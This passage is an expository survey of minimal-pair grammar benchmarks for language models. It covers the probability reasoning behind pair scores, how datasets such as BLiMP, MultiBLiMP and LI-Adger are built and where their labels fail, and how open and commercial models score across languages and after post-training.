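The same thing can happen with no change in number. "He went to the store" is more probable than "Cordelia went to the store", and should be, because people write about unnamed men far more often than about anyone called Cordelia. "He went to the store herself" has the wrong reflexive, but a reader will take it as a slip for "He went to the store himself" or "She went to the store herself", both much more common messages than "Cordelia went to the store herself". A model may therefore assign the ungrammatical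 string a higher probability than the Cordelia sentence even if it has learned how reflexives work. Keeping Cordelia in both strings and changing only "herself" to "himself" would give a much better test.

A bias pair is designed to measure the difference in message probability that a grammar pair is designed to cancel. "Boys are good at math" and "Girls are good at math" are both free of errors, so on this account their log-ratio is log P(m) for one message minus log P(m) for the other.

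### Three predictions and 280,000 pairs

Hu and colleagues derived three predictions from this framework and tested them on about 280,000 pairs. Most came from BLiMP and from SCaMP, an English collection with 67,000 plausible pairs and 67,000 deliberately implausible ones. Two Chinese collections, ZhoBLiMP and SLING, added about 75,000 pairs, and SyntaxGym, a smaller hand-designed English test, added 1,018. They used GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B for English, and versions of GPT-2 and Llama-3-8B trained on Chinese text for Chinese. None of the models had been tuned to follow instructions.

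The first prediction was that the log-probabilities of the two strings in a pair would be correlated. If probability depended on grammar alone, every ungrammatical string would have a probability near zero, regardless of its partner. If the message matters too, both strings should be fairly probable when the message is ordinary and improbable when it is strange. The correlation was strong in both languages and, as predicted, weaker when the strings in a pair were further apart in meaning. The team measured that distance by using a separate model to turn sentences into vectors and comparing them. This is a fairly weak test, because even a model with no grasp of grammar would give correlated probabilities to strings that share most of their words.

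The second prediction was that the difference between people's ratings of the two sentences in a pair would track the difference between the sentences' log-probabilities. This follows if raters respond both to how plausible a message is and to how many errors the sentence contains, because the plausibility then cancels within a pair, just as P(m) does. The English ratings covered 1,883 pairs from articles in the journal *Linguistic Inquiry*, and the Chinese ratings covered 213 pairs from a syntax textbook. Native speakers had rated each sentence on its own, on a seven-point scale.

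Many of these pairs matched unrelated sentences. One put a correct sentence about bruised apples with "The submarine emerged an abrupt emergence". The team therefore dropped the quarter of pairs whose strings differed most in spelling. Among the rest, larger gaps in human ratings went with larger gaps in log-probability, in both English and Chinese. This is better evidence than the first result because the ratings come from people, independently of the models.

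Another part of the second prediction is that the match between models and people should weaken as the two strings differ more in meaning. In English it generally did, most clearly among the least similar pairs, but in Chinese there was no clear pattern. Hu and colleagues suggest several explanations: the Chinese pairs covered a narrower range of similarity, Chinese speakers' ratings may reflect somewhat different factors, and the model that measured similarity may have been worse. The Chinese groups were also small. The pairs were divided into ten groups by similarity, with at most 21 in each Chinese group, and a correlation computed from 21 pairs can easily be off by several tenths. The Chinese result therefore doesn't confirm this part of the prediction, but it is only weak evidence against it.

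### Why the two kinds overlap

The third prediction was that, without pairing, probability might separate grammatical from ungrammatical strings poorly. The measure here is the area under the curve, or AUC. The curve plots the share of grammatical strings that score above a threshold against the share of ungrammatical strings that do, for every possible threshold. The area is 1 if some threshold separates the two kinds perfectly and 0.5 if the score carries no information. It also equals the probability that a random grammatical string scores higher than a random ungrammatical one.

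Pair accuracy is nearly the same calculation, but it compares each grammatical phrase only with its own partner. For the four phrases about keys and dogs, pair accuracy is 100%. The AUC is 0.75, because it compares every grammatical phrase with every ungrammatical one, and the model gets three of the four comparisons right.

Hu and colleagues pooled the sentences from five English datasets and tried five scores, which were the sum, the average, SLOR, and two that compare a string's probability with what drawing words at random would give. Neither GPT-2 nor Llama-3-70B reached an AUC above 0.75 with any score, and the average and SLOR did best. But on the minimal pairs in three of these datasets, the same models had a pair accuracy of about 80%.

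Their framework allows for this gap. A grammatical string has a head start of log(K/ε) over an ungrammatical one, but the two may express different messages, and the difference in log P(m) can exceed the head start. In a pool of minimal pairs, the grammatical and ungrammatical strings express the same set of messages, so neither group's messages are more probable on average and the AUC must be above 0.5. How far above depends on how widely log P(m) varies. Suppose log P(m) is normally distributed and the head start is 5.70, as in the moon example. If the standard deviation of log P(m) is 2, the AUC is 0.98. If it is 6, the AUC falls to 0.75. Pair accuracy would be 100% in both cases, because the two strings in a pair share a message.

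In a pool that was not built from pairs, the AUC can drop below 0.5 if the ungrammatical sentences happen to express more common messages. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, found AUCs of 0.44 to 0.47 for four models on a set of unpaired Russian sentences, even after dividing by length, so the ungrammatical sentences tended to score slightly higher than the grammatical ones.

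If a model gives any ungrammatical sentence a probability above zero, no threshold on the raw probability of finished sentences can separate all the grammatical ones from all the ungrammatical ones. The probabilities of all finished sentences add up to at most one, so if an ungrammatical sentence has a probability of one in a billion, at most a billion sentences can be as probable as that. A language has infinitely many grammatical sentences because it has no longest one, so all but a finite number of them must be less probable than the ungrammatical sentence. This does not rule out a perfect threshold for a finite test set, or for scores that correct for length.

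Hu and colleagues find it puzzling that models which almost always write grammatical text separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences so badly by likelihood. Their own framework explains much of this. Errors together make up only about ε of the text, so a model sampling sentences at random will seldom write one. But a common sentence with a mistake in it can be more probable than a correct sentence about something unusual.

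The success of the third prediction is not strong evidence that the framework is right. The prediction is only that separation may be poor, so an AUC of 0.9 would not have contradicted it. But the low AUC values no longer support the threshold objection, since a model that had learned the rules well could produce them.

### What the assumptions cost

The framework assumes that each message has exactly one grammatical wording, but "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents" describe the same event. Hu and colleagues handle this by defining a message as a meaning plus a choice of wording, so the two sentences express different messages. This keeps the mathematics simple, but P(m) then includes all of writers' preferences about style and word order. It also makes it harder to check whether two strings share a message, because no one can observe messages defined this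 way. The team's similarity measure is only a proxy, and it may reflect shared vocabulary as well as shared meaning.

The other large assumption is that errors are rare. The correct string should be more likely because writers usually get the form right. Where they mostly use the other form, a model that matches the text will give that form the higher likelihood, and the test will count this as a failure. This may have happened with the Ukrainian vocative, on which models scored far below chance, if much of the text they learned from uses the plain form of the name. The score would then reflect how people write and be a poor measure of whether the model has learned the standard rule.

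Some grammatical errors are also more common than others. Wang and colleagues cite "The key to the cabinets are on the table". People make this mistake so often that the sentence is almost certainly more likely to occur than a long grammatical one about a key too rusty for its keyhole. Hu and colleagues allow that the error rate may vary somewhat between messages, and give sentences with several nested clauses as a possible example. Their argument requires the error rate to vary much less than the probabilities of the messages do. That is plausible for a broad collection of sentences, but less safe to assume when a test compares two constructions and one is much easier to get wrong.

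The argument also assumes that the model has learned the statistics of text reasonably well. This is probably true of a large model trained on web text, but a small or damaged model may give a correct string a low probability for reasons unrelated to messages or errors.

### What critics can still say

The framework shows that if writers follow a grammar with occasional errors, a good model of their text will assign a higher likelihood to the correct string in a well-matched pair. A grammar score relies on the reverse inference, that a model which does this has learned a rule. Critics can accept the mathematics and still argue that a model might produce the same result from the frequencies of short word sequences, with nothing inside it that corresponds to G. Pairs with many words between subject and verb, and pairs with nonsensical content, make this explanation less plausible, but the framework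 cannot rule it out.

It also makes failures hard to interpret. A perfect model tested on ideal pairs would have a pair accuracy close to 100%, so an accuracy of 80% means either that the model lacks some rules or that the sentences in some pairs do not convey the same message. Someone defending the model can blame the pairs, but that explanation needs independent evidence that the messages differ. For instance, the researcher can check whether the model also prefers the more common message when both sentences are correct, as with "He went to the store" and "Cordelia went to the store".

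Hu and colleagues quote a second article by the same three critics, who argue that if models need pairs to tell good sentences from bad ones, that is itself "an inherent discrepancy from humans". Hu and her coauthors reply that a test has to suit the system it is testing, and that asking a model directly underestimates what it has learned. People are not flawless judges of single sentences either. In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, 43% of participants accepted sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which the original study had coded as ungrammatical.

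The critics have the better case if the question is whether models judge sentences as people do, since the pair test gives models a different task from the one people do. Their objection matters much less for checking whether debiasing has damaged a model's grammar, because that check compares the model before and after debiasing on the same pairs and needs no human standard.

A different kind of evidence, from models' internal states, now challenges Katzir's claim that language models don't distinguish grammaticality from likelihood. Wang and colleagues took 50,000 sentences, corrupted copies of them by inserting, deleting or shuffling tokens, and trained a simple classifier to tell the originals from the corrupted copies using a model's internal states. On standard English tests, the classifier separated unpaired grammatical and ungrammatical sentences better than the model's probabilities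 did. For Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, the English-trained classifier reached an AUC of 0.83 on Swedish, against 0.66 for probability. Probability was better than the classifier at telling plausible sentences from implausible ones when both were grammatical, which suggests that the classifier had picked up something closer to grammar than to likelihood.

Li and Kim reached a similar result in 25 models with an even simpler method. They averaged the models' internal states for grammatical sentences and for ungrammatical ones, took the difference, and sorted new sentences by where they fell along that line. The method also worked on many kinds of grammatical error they had not fitted it to and, to some degree, on other languages.

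Likelihood comparison remains useful despite both results. On Dutch minimal pairs, plain probability beat the classifier in all four models that Wang and colleagues tested, by 0.86 to 0.84 in the closest case. A classifier can also find information in a model's internal states that the model makes little use of when it predicts words. The classifier's scores correlated only weakly with string probabilities, so a drop in pair accuracy after debiasing need not mean that the model has lost the distinction the classifier detects.

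## Where do the pairs come from, and what can be wrong with them?

When a model gets pairs wrong, the pairs may be flawed, so a researcher needs to know how they were made. A computer generated some collections by filling in templates. For others, people wrote the pairs by hand, took them from linguistics papers or altered real sentences.

### Pairs from templates

For each paradigm in *BLiMP*, Warstadt and colleagues wrote a template that fixes the order of the phrases in both sentences, and a script fills the slots from a vocabulary of over 3,000 entries. Each entry has labels for properties such as number, whether a noun names a living thing and what kind of object a verb takes, so the script can choose words that fit together. One template produces the pair "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". Another, which tests quantifiers, produces "No boy knew fewer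 than six guys" and "No boy knew at most six guys".

Templates produce pairs with little effort and give exact control over the difference between the two sentences. They also supply ungrammatical sentences, which are rare in ordinary text. However, a template can produce a thousand sentences with much the same structure, and some of them are odd. Warstadt and colleagues give the example "Sam ran around some glaciers". Templates written for one language can also miss what matters in another. *TatBLiMP* (2026), a test for Tatar, takes its list of phenomena from *BLiMP* by way of a Turkish test. It therefore leaves out vowel harmony, the rule that the vowels of a suffix must match those of the stem, although mistakes in vowel harmony are among the first a Tatar speaker notices.

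In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2023) generated plausible and implausible versions of a test called SCaMP. The versions have identical structures and differ only in word choice, so comparing them shows how much plausibility matters. One pair contrasts the grammatical "The book on the chair is blue" with the ungrammatical "The book was on the chair is blue", and harder pairs add "in the room" and "by the kitchen".

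### Pairs written by hand or taken from papers

Writing pairs by hand avoids odd sentences but produces fewer pairs. Hu and colleagues describe SyntaxGym, the smallest of their English tests, as manually designed to avoid implausible sentences. An invented pair in this style is "The nurse who helped the pilots is tired" and "The nurse who helped the pilots are tired". *BLiMP-RO* (2026), a Romanian test, has about ten hand-written pairs for each construction. With ten pairs, one mistake changes the accuracy by ten percentage points, and the 95% interval around a score of 80% is about ±25 points.

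Linguistics papers, which routinely print a good sentence beside a bad one, are another source. The LI-Adger dataset has 519 sentence types, 300 from the journal *Linguistic Inquiry* and 219 from a syntax textbook by David Adger. For each type, linguists wrote eight plausible sentences with the same structure, and a large pool of speakers rated them. One pair is "John tried to win" and "John tried himself to win". The dataset covers far more kinds of structure than *BLiMP*, but is much smaller and doesn't label the phenomenon each pair tests.

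Its labels also depend on the judgments of the linguists who wrote the papers, and ordinary speakers sometimes disagree. The dataset marks "Sarah accurately counted the change" as ungrammatical and "Sarah counted the change accurately" as grammatical. Speakers rated the two almost equally, with averages of 1.21 and 1.23 on a standardized scale, but a model that prefers the first is scored as wrong.

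### Pairs from real sentences

To cover 101 languages, Jumelet and colleagues made the pairs in *MultiBLiMP* from real text. Their program finds a subject and its verb in Universal Dependencies, a collection of texts in which annotators have marked each word's grammatical role. It then looks up another form of the verb and swaps it in, so that "The boys walk" becomes "The boys walks". This produced 128,321 pairs.

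The program also has to check that the language has the rule. In Turkish, a plural subject can take a plural verb but more often takes a singular one, so swapping the forms does not create a mistake. The program counts how often subject and verb match. When the subject comes first, 98.9% of plural subjects in the Dutch texts have a plural verb, against 16.1% in the Turkish ones. The program drops a pattern only if the share is significantly below 90%, so it also keeps patterns with too little data to decide. For 14 of the 101 languages, no pattern had a share significantly above 90%, so some of their "ungrammatical" sentences may be grammatical.

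The method provides natural sentences in languages that have no other test, but it covers only agreement, and the team could only spot-check the results. Because the sentences come from real text, a model may have read the correct one during training and may favor it for that reason alone. Templates avoid this risk. *RuBLiMP* (2024), which builds Russian pairs from open collections of text, removes test sentences that models may have seen.

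The method used to make the pairs can change the score. *QFrBLiMP* (2025), a test of Quebec French, found that nearly all models scored higher on its own pairs than on the 255 French pairs in *MultiBLiMP*, although the two sets of scores were strongly correlated. It attributes the gap to its tighter control over vocabulary. The gap may also arise because *QFrBLiMP* covers 20 phenomena and *MultiBLiMP* covers only agreement.

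### Labels that speakers reject

To validate *BLiMP*, Warstadt and colleagues took five pairs from each paradigm and asked 20 people to choose the better sentence in each pair. The majority chose the sentence labeled as correct in 96.4% of pairs, and individuals did so 88.6% of the time. The researchers kept a paradigm only if the majority agreed with the label on at least four of its five pairs, which excluded two.

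Five pairs out of a thousand is a small sample. If a fifth of a paradigm's pairs had labels that most people reject, five random pairs would still pass 74% of the time.

Guofang Tang and Zheng Qu reexamined these judgments in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*. In 19 of the 348 pairs in the released validation file, or 5.5%, at most half of the judges had chosen the sentence labeled as correct. One is "James is pleasant to flee from" against "James is apt to flee from", which split the judges evenly. In the Quebec French test, the share was 6.6%. Tang and Qu note that such a pair may still be valid, because judges may speak different dialects or find both sentences passable. But if the sample is representative, a model that agreed with the majority of speakers on every pair would score about 95% on *BLiMP*, and a model that scored higher would match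 the labels better than the majority does.

### Odd sentences

Warstadt and colleagues argue that implausible sentences do no harm, because the two sentences in a pair are equally implausible. Hu and colleagues' framework leads to the same conclusion, since the probability of the message cancels when the two sentences are compared, however small it is. In *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, Héctor Javier Vázquez Martínez and colleagues question whether anyone can rule out an interaction between a sentence's oddness and the rule it tests. They cite evidence that implausibility can affect people's judgments even when they choose between two sentences.

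SCaMP allows a direct comparison between plausible and implausible pairs. McCoy and Griffiths trained small neural networks on 8.5 million words that parents had spoken to their children. On the pairs without nested phrases, a standard network scored 73.2% on the plausible version and 71.2% on the implausible one. A second network, which they had first trained on artificial languages, scored 73.3% and 72.1%. Implausibility therefore lowered these networks' scores by one or two points on average. This drop is small, but it is as large as some of the differences researchers look for in debiasing studies, and it could be larger for particular rules.

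### Passing without the rule

Uniform templates are a more serious problem because a program can pass without using the grammatical rule. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues tested this on *BLiMP* and on Zorro, a similar collection with a simpler vocabulary, designed for models trained on speech to children.

They began with 5-gram models, which predict each word from the four before it and so cannot connect a verb with a distant subject. They trained one on words and one on parts of speech, using transcripts of speech to children, and compared them with BabyBERTa, a small neural model trained on the same transcripts. At least one of the 5-gram models beat BabyBERTa on 11 of Zorro's 23 paradigms, and on 21 or 23 of *BLiMP*'s 67 (the paper gives both numbers). But BabyBERTa's average on Zorro was much higher, at 78.9% against 63.4% and 57.6% for the 5-gram models.

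They then wrote a simple rule for each paradigm that ignored sentence structure. These rules got 94.0% of Zorro's pairs right and 84.4% of *BLiMP*'s, above GPT-2's 81.5%. In each collection, they got every pair right in 14 paradigms. In *BLiMP*'s subject–verb paradigms, for example, the subject is always the first noun, so matching the verb to the first noun works even if another noun stands in between. One of Zorro's paradigms can be solved by choosing the sentence whose third-last word is "the".

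The 5-gram models are better evidence than the rules. The person who writes a rule for a paradigm can see which sentences are correct, while a language model learns from unlabeled text and has no reason to favor a "the" third from last. The rules therefore show that a paradigm is too uniform for us to tell how a model passes it. They don't show that models use such rules, and Vázquez Martínez and colleagues don't claim this. The 5-gram models also learned from ordinary text without labels, so when they pass a paradigm, familiar word sequences are enough to pass it.

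Warstadt and colleagues had already run a 5-gram model on *BLiMP* as a baseline. The model, trained on 3.1 billion tokens of news text, scored only 61.2%, and they concluded that local word statistics are probably not enough to solve the test. This is compatible with the later criticism, which applies to only some of the paradigms. Four of the six subject–verb paradigms put the verb directly after its subject, and the 5-gram model did nearly as well on these as the neural models. The other two put another noun between the subject and the verb, and the 5-gram model scored far below chance on them. GPT-2 lost 22 points when such a noun was present but stayed above chance. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues estimate that about half of *BLiMP*'s paradigms cannot separate the two kinds of model.

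They recommend the LI-Adger dataset instead, and sorted its sentences into 2,391 pairs. All the neural models they tested fell further short of people on it than on *BLiMP*. A trigram model, which looks back only two words, did as well as the BabyBERTa models when scored with SLOR, which corrects for length and word frequency. This comparison favors the trigram model, which learned from 100 million words, about 20 times as many as the BabyBERTa version trained on speech to children. The dataset also shows how much a score depends on particular words. Within each set of eight sentences that share a structure, people's ratings varied by 0.29 standard deviations on average, and the neural models' scores by 0.45 to 0.55.

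Later collections address part of the criticism. *MultiBLiMP* takes its sentences from real text, so the subject is not always the first noun, and it balances pairs with and without misleading nouns between the subject and the verb. Other researchers have enlarged *BLiMP*'s vocabulary but kept its templates, so a model could still pick the grammatical sentence using a rule about word position.

### Word frequency and length

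White and Arase (2026) enlarged the vocabulary in *FreqBLiMP*. They regenerated all 67 paradigms three times, once each with common, rare and very rare nouns, verbs and adjectives. The typical word occurs about 11 times per million words of text in the common version and about once in 14 million in the very rare one. The new versions also repeat words less often. Their 20 most frequent words account for less than 5% of the nouns, verbs and adjectives, compared with 14.3% in the original.

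Rare words made every sentence much less likely but hardly changed which sentence in a pair the models preferred. The accuracy of seven models was only 0.6 to 2.6 points lower with very rare words than with common ones. The losses were mostly in pairs that require knowledge of a particular word. To prefer "These enterprisers were lugged by the gasman" to "These enterprisers were lolled by the gasman", a model must know that "lug" takes an object and "loll" does not. Another pair requires knowing that a "bhikkhuni", a Buddhist nun, is a woman. Accuracy held steady or improved slightly on pairs about agreement, where the ending of the word gives the necessary information.

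Word frequency distorts the score more when it differs between the two sentences of a pair. White and Arase measure frequency on the Zipf scale, where one step is a tenfold difference. If the correct word is one step rarer than the incorrect one, the log-ratio falls by log 10, or 2.30, all else being equal. In the previous section's example about the moon, the grammatical rule added 5.70 to the log-ratio, so the correct word would have to be about 300 times as rare as the incorrect one to cancel it. For a small model with weaker preferences, a much smaller frequency difference would be enough.

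*QFrBLiMP* has a pair that may show this effect. The labeled sentence is "Les copinages ont occupé la moitié de l'émission", and its partner differs only in using the English loanword "plugs" instead of "copinages". Eleven of 12 native speakers chose "copinages", but only two of ten models did. Tang and Qu name rare words as one likely source of such disagreements, though they did not isolate the cause.

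Jumelet and colleagues modeled how the log-ratio depends on the properties of each pair and found that it was also lower when the correct verb form split into more tokens than the incorrect one. This held for both the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 and small models trained on a single language. Greater distance between subject and verb did not lower the log-ratio, although one would expect distance to matter more than token count.

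### The text before the pair

The standard procedure scores each sentence on its own, but in use a model usually reads other text first. *Language model acceptability judgements are not always robust to context* (2022) put other sentences in front of the pairs and scored the pairs again. Acceptable sentences raised pair accuracy by up to 20 points, and ungrammatical ones lowered it sharply. The effect grew with the length of the added text and depended heavily on whether that text illustrated the same grammatical phenomenon as the pair. Unrelated sentences from Wikipedia made no significant difference.

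This isn't necessarily a flaw in the models, since people's ratings also shift with context. *How Furiously Can Colourless Green Ideas Sleep?* describes earlier experiments in which the ratings moved closer together when the sentences appeared inside a document. But a pair accuracy measured on isolated sentences may not hold when the pairs follow a page of careless writing. A researcher who puts instructions or examples before the pairs must use the same text every time, or a change in the score may come from the text.

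### Checking a new set of pairs

Human judgments are the first check on a pair, but a few judges are not enough to reject it. Tang and Qu simulated small panels from the *BLiMP* data and compared them with the remaining judges. A single judge flagged 47% of the pairs that the others rejected, but the others rejected only 16% of the pairs that this judge flagged. For a panel of five, the figures were 44% and 32%. In *BLiMP-RO*, 50 to 56 native speakers judged every item. The question put to the judges also matters. For *RuBLiMP*, linguistics students judged whether a pair isolates the contrast it is meant to test, which can expose a pair with two differences even if everyone agrees on which sentence is better.

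Language models are a poor substitute for these judges. Tang and Qu had Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna check the same pairs. When the models chose the better sentence, they agreed with the human majority on 94% to 95% of *BLiMP* pairs, more often than a panel of five people did, but they caught only 9% to 20% of the pairs that people had rejected. They also flagged good pairs, which tended to be harder for other language models. Across the English and French tests, ten open models scored 18.9 points lower on the good pairs that Gemini's ratings flagged than on the good pairs they passed. Deleting everything Gemini flagged raised the models' accuracy by 5.6 points more than deleting random pairs. The ranking of the ten models barely changed, so deletion mainly distorts absolute scores. Tang and Qu advise sending flagged pairs to people instead of deleting them.

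An n-gram baseline shows which paradigms reveal anything beyond familiar word sequences. The researcher trains a 5-gram model, ideally on the same text as the language model, and scores it on the same pairs. These are the accuracies, in percent, that Warstadt and colleagues report for five of *BLiMP*'s groups:

| Group | 5-gram | GPT-2 | Individual people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular verb forms | 79.5 | 84.1 | 97.0 |
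| Argument structure | 71.9 | 78.3 | 90.0 |
| Determiner–noun agreement | 70.0 | 93.3 | 92.2 |
| Words such as "ever" | 45.5 | 78.9 | 88.1 |
| Ellipsis | 36.9 | 86.6 | 85.0 |

GPT-2's 84.1% on irregular forms is weak evidence that it learned a rule, because the 5-gram model scores within five points of it. Its 86.6% on ellipsis is much stronger evidence, because short word sequences favor the wrong sentence in most of those pairs, so GPT-2 must be using more than those sequences.

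Word frequency needs its own check when the two sentences contain different words. The researcher can report accuracy separately for the pairs in which the correct word is the rarer one. For a planned second test, on sound rules such as vowel harmony, *TatBLiMP* proposes matching the frequency of the word stems within each pair, changing only one sound, and reporting scores with and without a correction for length.

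Finally, each word form should be correct in half of its pairs and incorrect in the other half. Suppose a model favors "these" over "this" by 3.0 regardless of the noun, and its knowledge of agreement adds only 1.0. The log-ratio is then 4.0 when "these" is correct and −2.0 when "this" is correct. If "these" is correct in 90 of 100 pairs, the model's pair accuracy is 90% and its mean log-ratio is 3.4. In a balanced set, its accuracy is 50% and its mean log-ratio is 1.0, the amount that its knowledge of agreement adds. *BLiMP* includes mirror-image paradigms where possible, so that both "that chairs" and "those chair" appear as errors. One Zorro paradigm was slightly unbalanced, so always choosing "himself" scored 52.75%.

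*MultiBLiMP* cannot choose its sentences freely, so it balances them by sampling. It keeps at most 100 pairs for each type of agreement in a language and weights each candidate in inverse proportion to how common its features are, including the subject, the verb form and the distance between them. A pair whose subject occurs in 1% of the candidates is ten times as likely to be drawn first as an otherwise identical pair whose subject occurs in 10%.

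## How well do present models score, and do other tests of grammar agree?

Open models now make almost no mistakes with English agreement. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (Chen and Jumelet, 2026) scored six families of open models on the 101 languages of *MultiBLiMP*. Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 gave the correct sentence the higher probability in 99.2% of the English pairs. On *BLiMP*, which covers much more than agreement, GPT-2 scored 81.5% and individual people 88.6% in 2020.

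### Does the English score still separate strong models?

In the seven languages with the most text on the web, which include English, Russian and Spanish, the largest model of each family averaged between 97.0% and 98.9%, so the test separates them very little. TinyAya, with 3.35 billion parameters, reached 97.6%, and Gemma 4, with about nine times as many, reached 98.9%.

*BLiMP* has more varied pairs but a similar limit, because a model that agreed with the majority of speakers on every pair would score only about 95%. Model size also seems to help less than expected, since GPT-2 and the far larger Llama-3-70B both scored about 80% on the English pairs that Hu and colleagues used.

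When a commercial model returns no probabilities, researchers can only ask it which sentence is better. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* reports that answers from Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna matched the human majority 94% to 95% of the time. The standard error is about 1.2 points, so the test can't rank the three. An English score can still show that a small or damaged model is well below this level.

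A few contrasts remain hard. When Hu and her coauthors rescored two versions of GPT-3 in 2024, the models scored close to the maximum on everything except sentences with clauses nested inside one another. "The key the guest the porter greeted has turned up," an invented example, is ungrammatical because "the guest" has no verb. People were right about such sentences only 47.1% of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

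Other failures involve a community's preferred words. In one Quebec French pair, the sentence labeled correct uses "matériaux" for a painter's oil, acrylic and watercolor, and the other uses "médiums". Eleven of twelve native speakers chose "matériaux", but only two of ten open models and none of the three commercial models did.

### The spread across languages

Chen and Jumelet sorted the 101 languages by how much text each has in Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. The table gives average pair accuracies in percent. The last two columns average the scores of the largest model in each family, before and after post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant.

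| Tokens of web text | Languages | Gemma 4 (31B) | Llama 3 (8B) | Six models before post-training | Six models after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 100 billion | 7 | 98.9 | 97.1 | 97.9 | 94.5 |
| 1 to 100 billion | 38 | 97.8 | 91.9 | 93.9 | 89.9 |
| 10 million to 1 billion | 20 | 88.2 | 82.9 | 83.2 | 79.0 |
| 10 million or less | 36 | 68.6 | 65.0 | 65.3 | 62.5 |

The best model's score falls by 30 points from the top row to the bottom. Common Crawl is only a stand-in for the models' training text, which their developers have not released. The scores for the languages in the bottom row are the least certain because those languages have the fewest test pairs.

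Some of the shortfall comes from scoring sentences without context. Before each sentence, Chen and Jumelet added a statement naming its language, written in that language, such as "Dies ist ein Satz auf Deutsch" for German. This raised the average score of Gemma 4 before post-training from 85.6% to 88.4% across all languages. Across the models they tested, it helped most in languages with little web text and hardly at all in those with the most. A sentence on its own in a rare language may give a model too little evidence of which language it is reading, in which case the score understates what the model has learned.

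Agreement is also an easy part of grammar in many languages. *BLiMPPI* (2026) tests polarity items, which are words like "ever", and compares its results with *MultiBLiMP*'s results on agreement in 28 languages that both cover. The table shows six of these languages, and each cell gives the accuracy on polarity items and then on agreement.

| Language | Polarity pairs | Average of six models | Small one-language model | Gemma 27B |
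|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icelandic | 47 | 66.7 / 86.4 | 91.5 / 98.4 | 93.6 / 96.0 |
| Armenian | 42 | 73.4 / 91.8 | 95.2 / 98.4 | 97.6 / 97.9 |
| Greek | 87 | 87.5 / 98.6 | 93.1 / 98.8 | 96.6 / 99.5 |
| Slovak | 294 | 80.7 / 90.3 | 96.3 / 95.2 | 95.6 / 95.7 |
| Urdu | 60 | 86.1 / 95.4 | 95.0 / 96.4 | 96.7 / 97.5 |
| Dutch | 1,771 | 87.9 / 96.3 | 86.6 / 97.3 | 95.8 / 97.6 |

On average, polarity items appear 8 to 20 points harder than agreement, but for Gemma the gap is never more than three points. Much of the average gap comes from models that had seen little of the language. EuroLLM, for example, got only three of the 47 Icelandic pairs right. With 47 pairs, a single pair changes the score by about two points, so the Dutch row is the most reliable.

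The small model in the fourth column, from the Goldfish family, was trained on about a gigabyte of text in a single language. It scored 98.4% on Icelandic agreement, compared with 91.0% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama. For agreement in a less common language, the amount of training text in that language seems to matter more than the size of the model.

### Models trained on child-sized amounts of text

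The BabyLM challenge, which began in 2023, asks researchers to train models on roughly the amount and kind of language a child encounters, using collections of about 10 million and 100 million words. *BLiMP* is still informative for models trained on this little text, because their scores are far from the ceiling. McCoy and Griffiths' networks, which learned from a similar amount of text, scored only about 73% on their own test.

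Bu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static and Linear*, used both collections to test whether human-like memory limits help a model learn. They trained networks with two or four layers, some of which gave less weight to distant words or to words with distracting material in between. They trained others on 2 billion tokens from a larger collection of mostly web text. The *BLiMP* scores were lower than those of large models but typical of BabyLM entries of this size.

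In one study, some models had a memory limit that loosened or tightened during training. Some of these scored higher on *BLiMP* than models with a fixed limit, but the fixed-limit models better predicted how long people take to read each word. A higher grammar score therefore doesn't imply a better model of human reading, even among otherwise similar networks.

### What post-training does to the score

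Post-training lowered pair accuracy in all six model families that Chen and Jumelet tested. Gemma 3's English score fell from 99.2% to 96.2%. Averaged over all languages, Qwen 3.5 lost 1.0 point and Gemma 4 lost 9.5, so the size of the loss depends heavily on the developer's post-training method or on how each model responds to the test.

In a pair-by-pair comparison, Gemma 4 got 14.5% of pairs right before post-training and wrong afterwards, while 2.9% changed in the other direction. The model's preference for the correct sentence before post-training tended to be weaker in the lost pairs, with a median log-ratio of 5.0, against 8.0 for the pairs it kept. But a log-ratio of 5.0 means that the correct sentence was about 150 times as likely as the incorrect one, so the typical lost pair was not a near-tie. One lost English pair contrasts "Many details remain to be worked out" with the same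 sentence using "remains". Of the 43 lost English pairs, 37 had no misleading noun between subject and verb.

Chen and Jumelet scored the original models on plain text but the post-trained models inside their chat format, whose markers lead the model to expect a conversation. The drop in score therefore combines the effects of the new weights and the new context, and Chen and Jumelet name the chat format as one possible contributor. Measuring grammar before and after further training, whether for debiasing or another purpose, requires using the same format both times.

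### Asking the model

The simplest alternative to comparing probabilities is to ask the model whether a sentence is grammatical. Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, put the question "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" to two versions of GPT-3 and to ChatGPT. They asked it ten times about each of 80 sentences, half of them ungrammatical, from eight areas of grammar.

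Of the 2,400 answers, 57.2% were right. The models answered yes 74.7% of the time, and none did better than chance on the ungrammatical sentences. The newer GPT-3 version, davinci-003, answered yes to nearly all the grammatical sentences but also to most of the ungrammatical ones, so its accuracy was only 55.6%. On average, 1.84 of a model's ten answers to a sentence differed from its usual answer. Some of this variation probably comes from the random way such systems pick words at default settings, which doesn't affect a comparison of probabilities.

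Dentella and colleagues argue that someone who has learned a rule both follows it and reliably recognizes violations of it. Most of the constructions they chose appear regularly in the models' own writing, so in their view a model that uses a construction but can't judge whether it is grammatical hasn't learned the rule as people do.

The reply, *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, argues that failed judgments don't show that a model lacks grammar. Hu and her coauthors rescored the sentences as pairs and also repeated the question with the exact instructions the human participants had seen, which asked for one of two letters. With those instructions, the tendency to say yes disappeared in every model except davinci-002. Both GPT-3 versions stayed near chance, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better than the human participants when scored against Dentella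 and colleagues' own labels. The low scores came partly from the question's wording and partly from the limits of those particular models.

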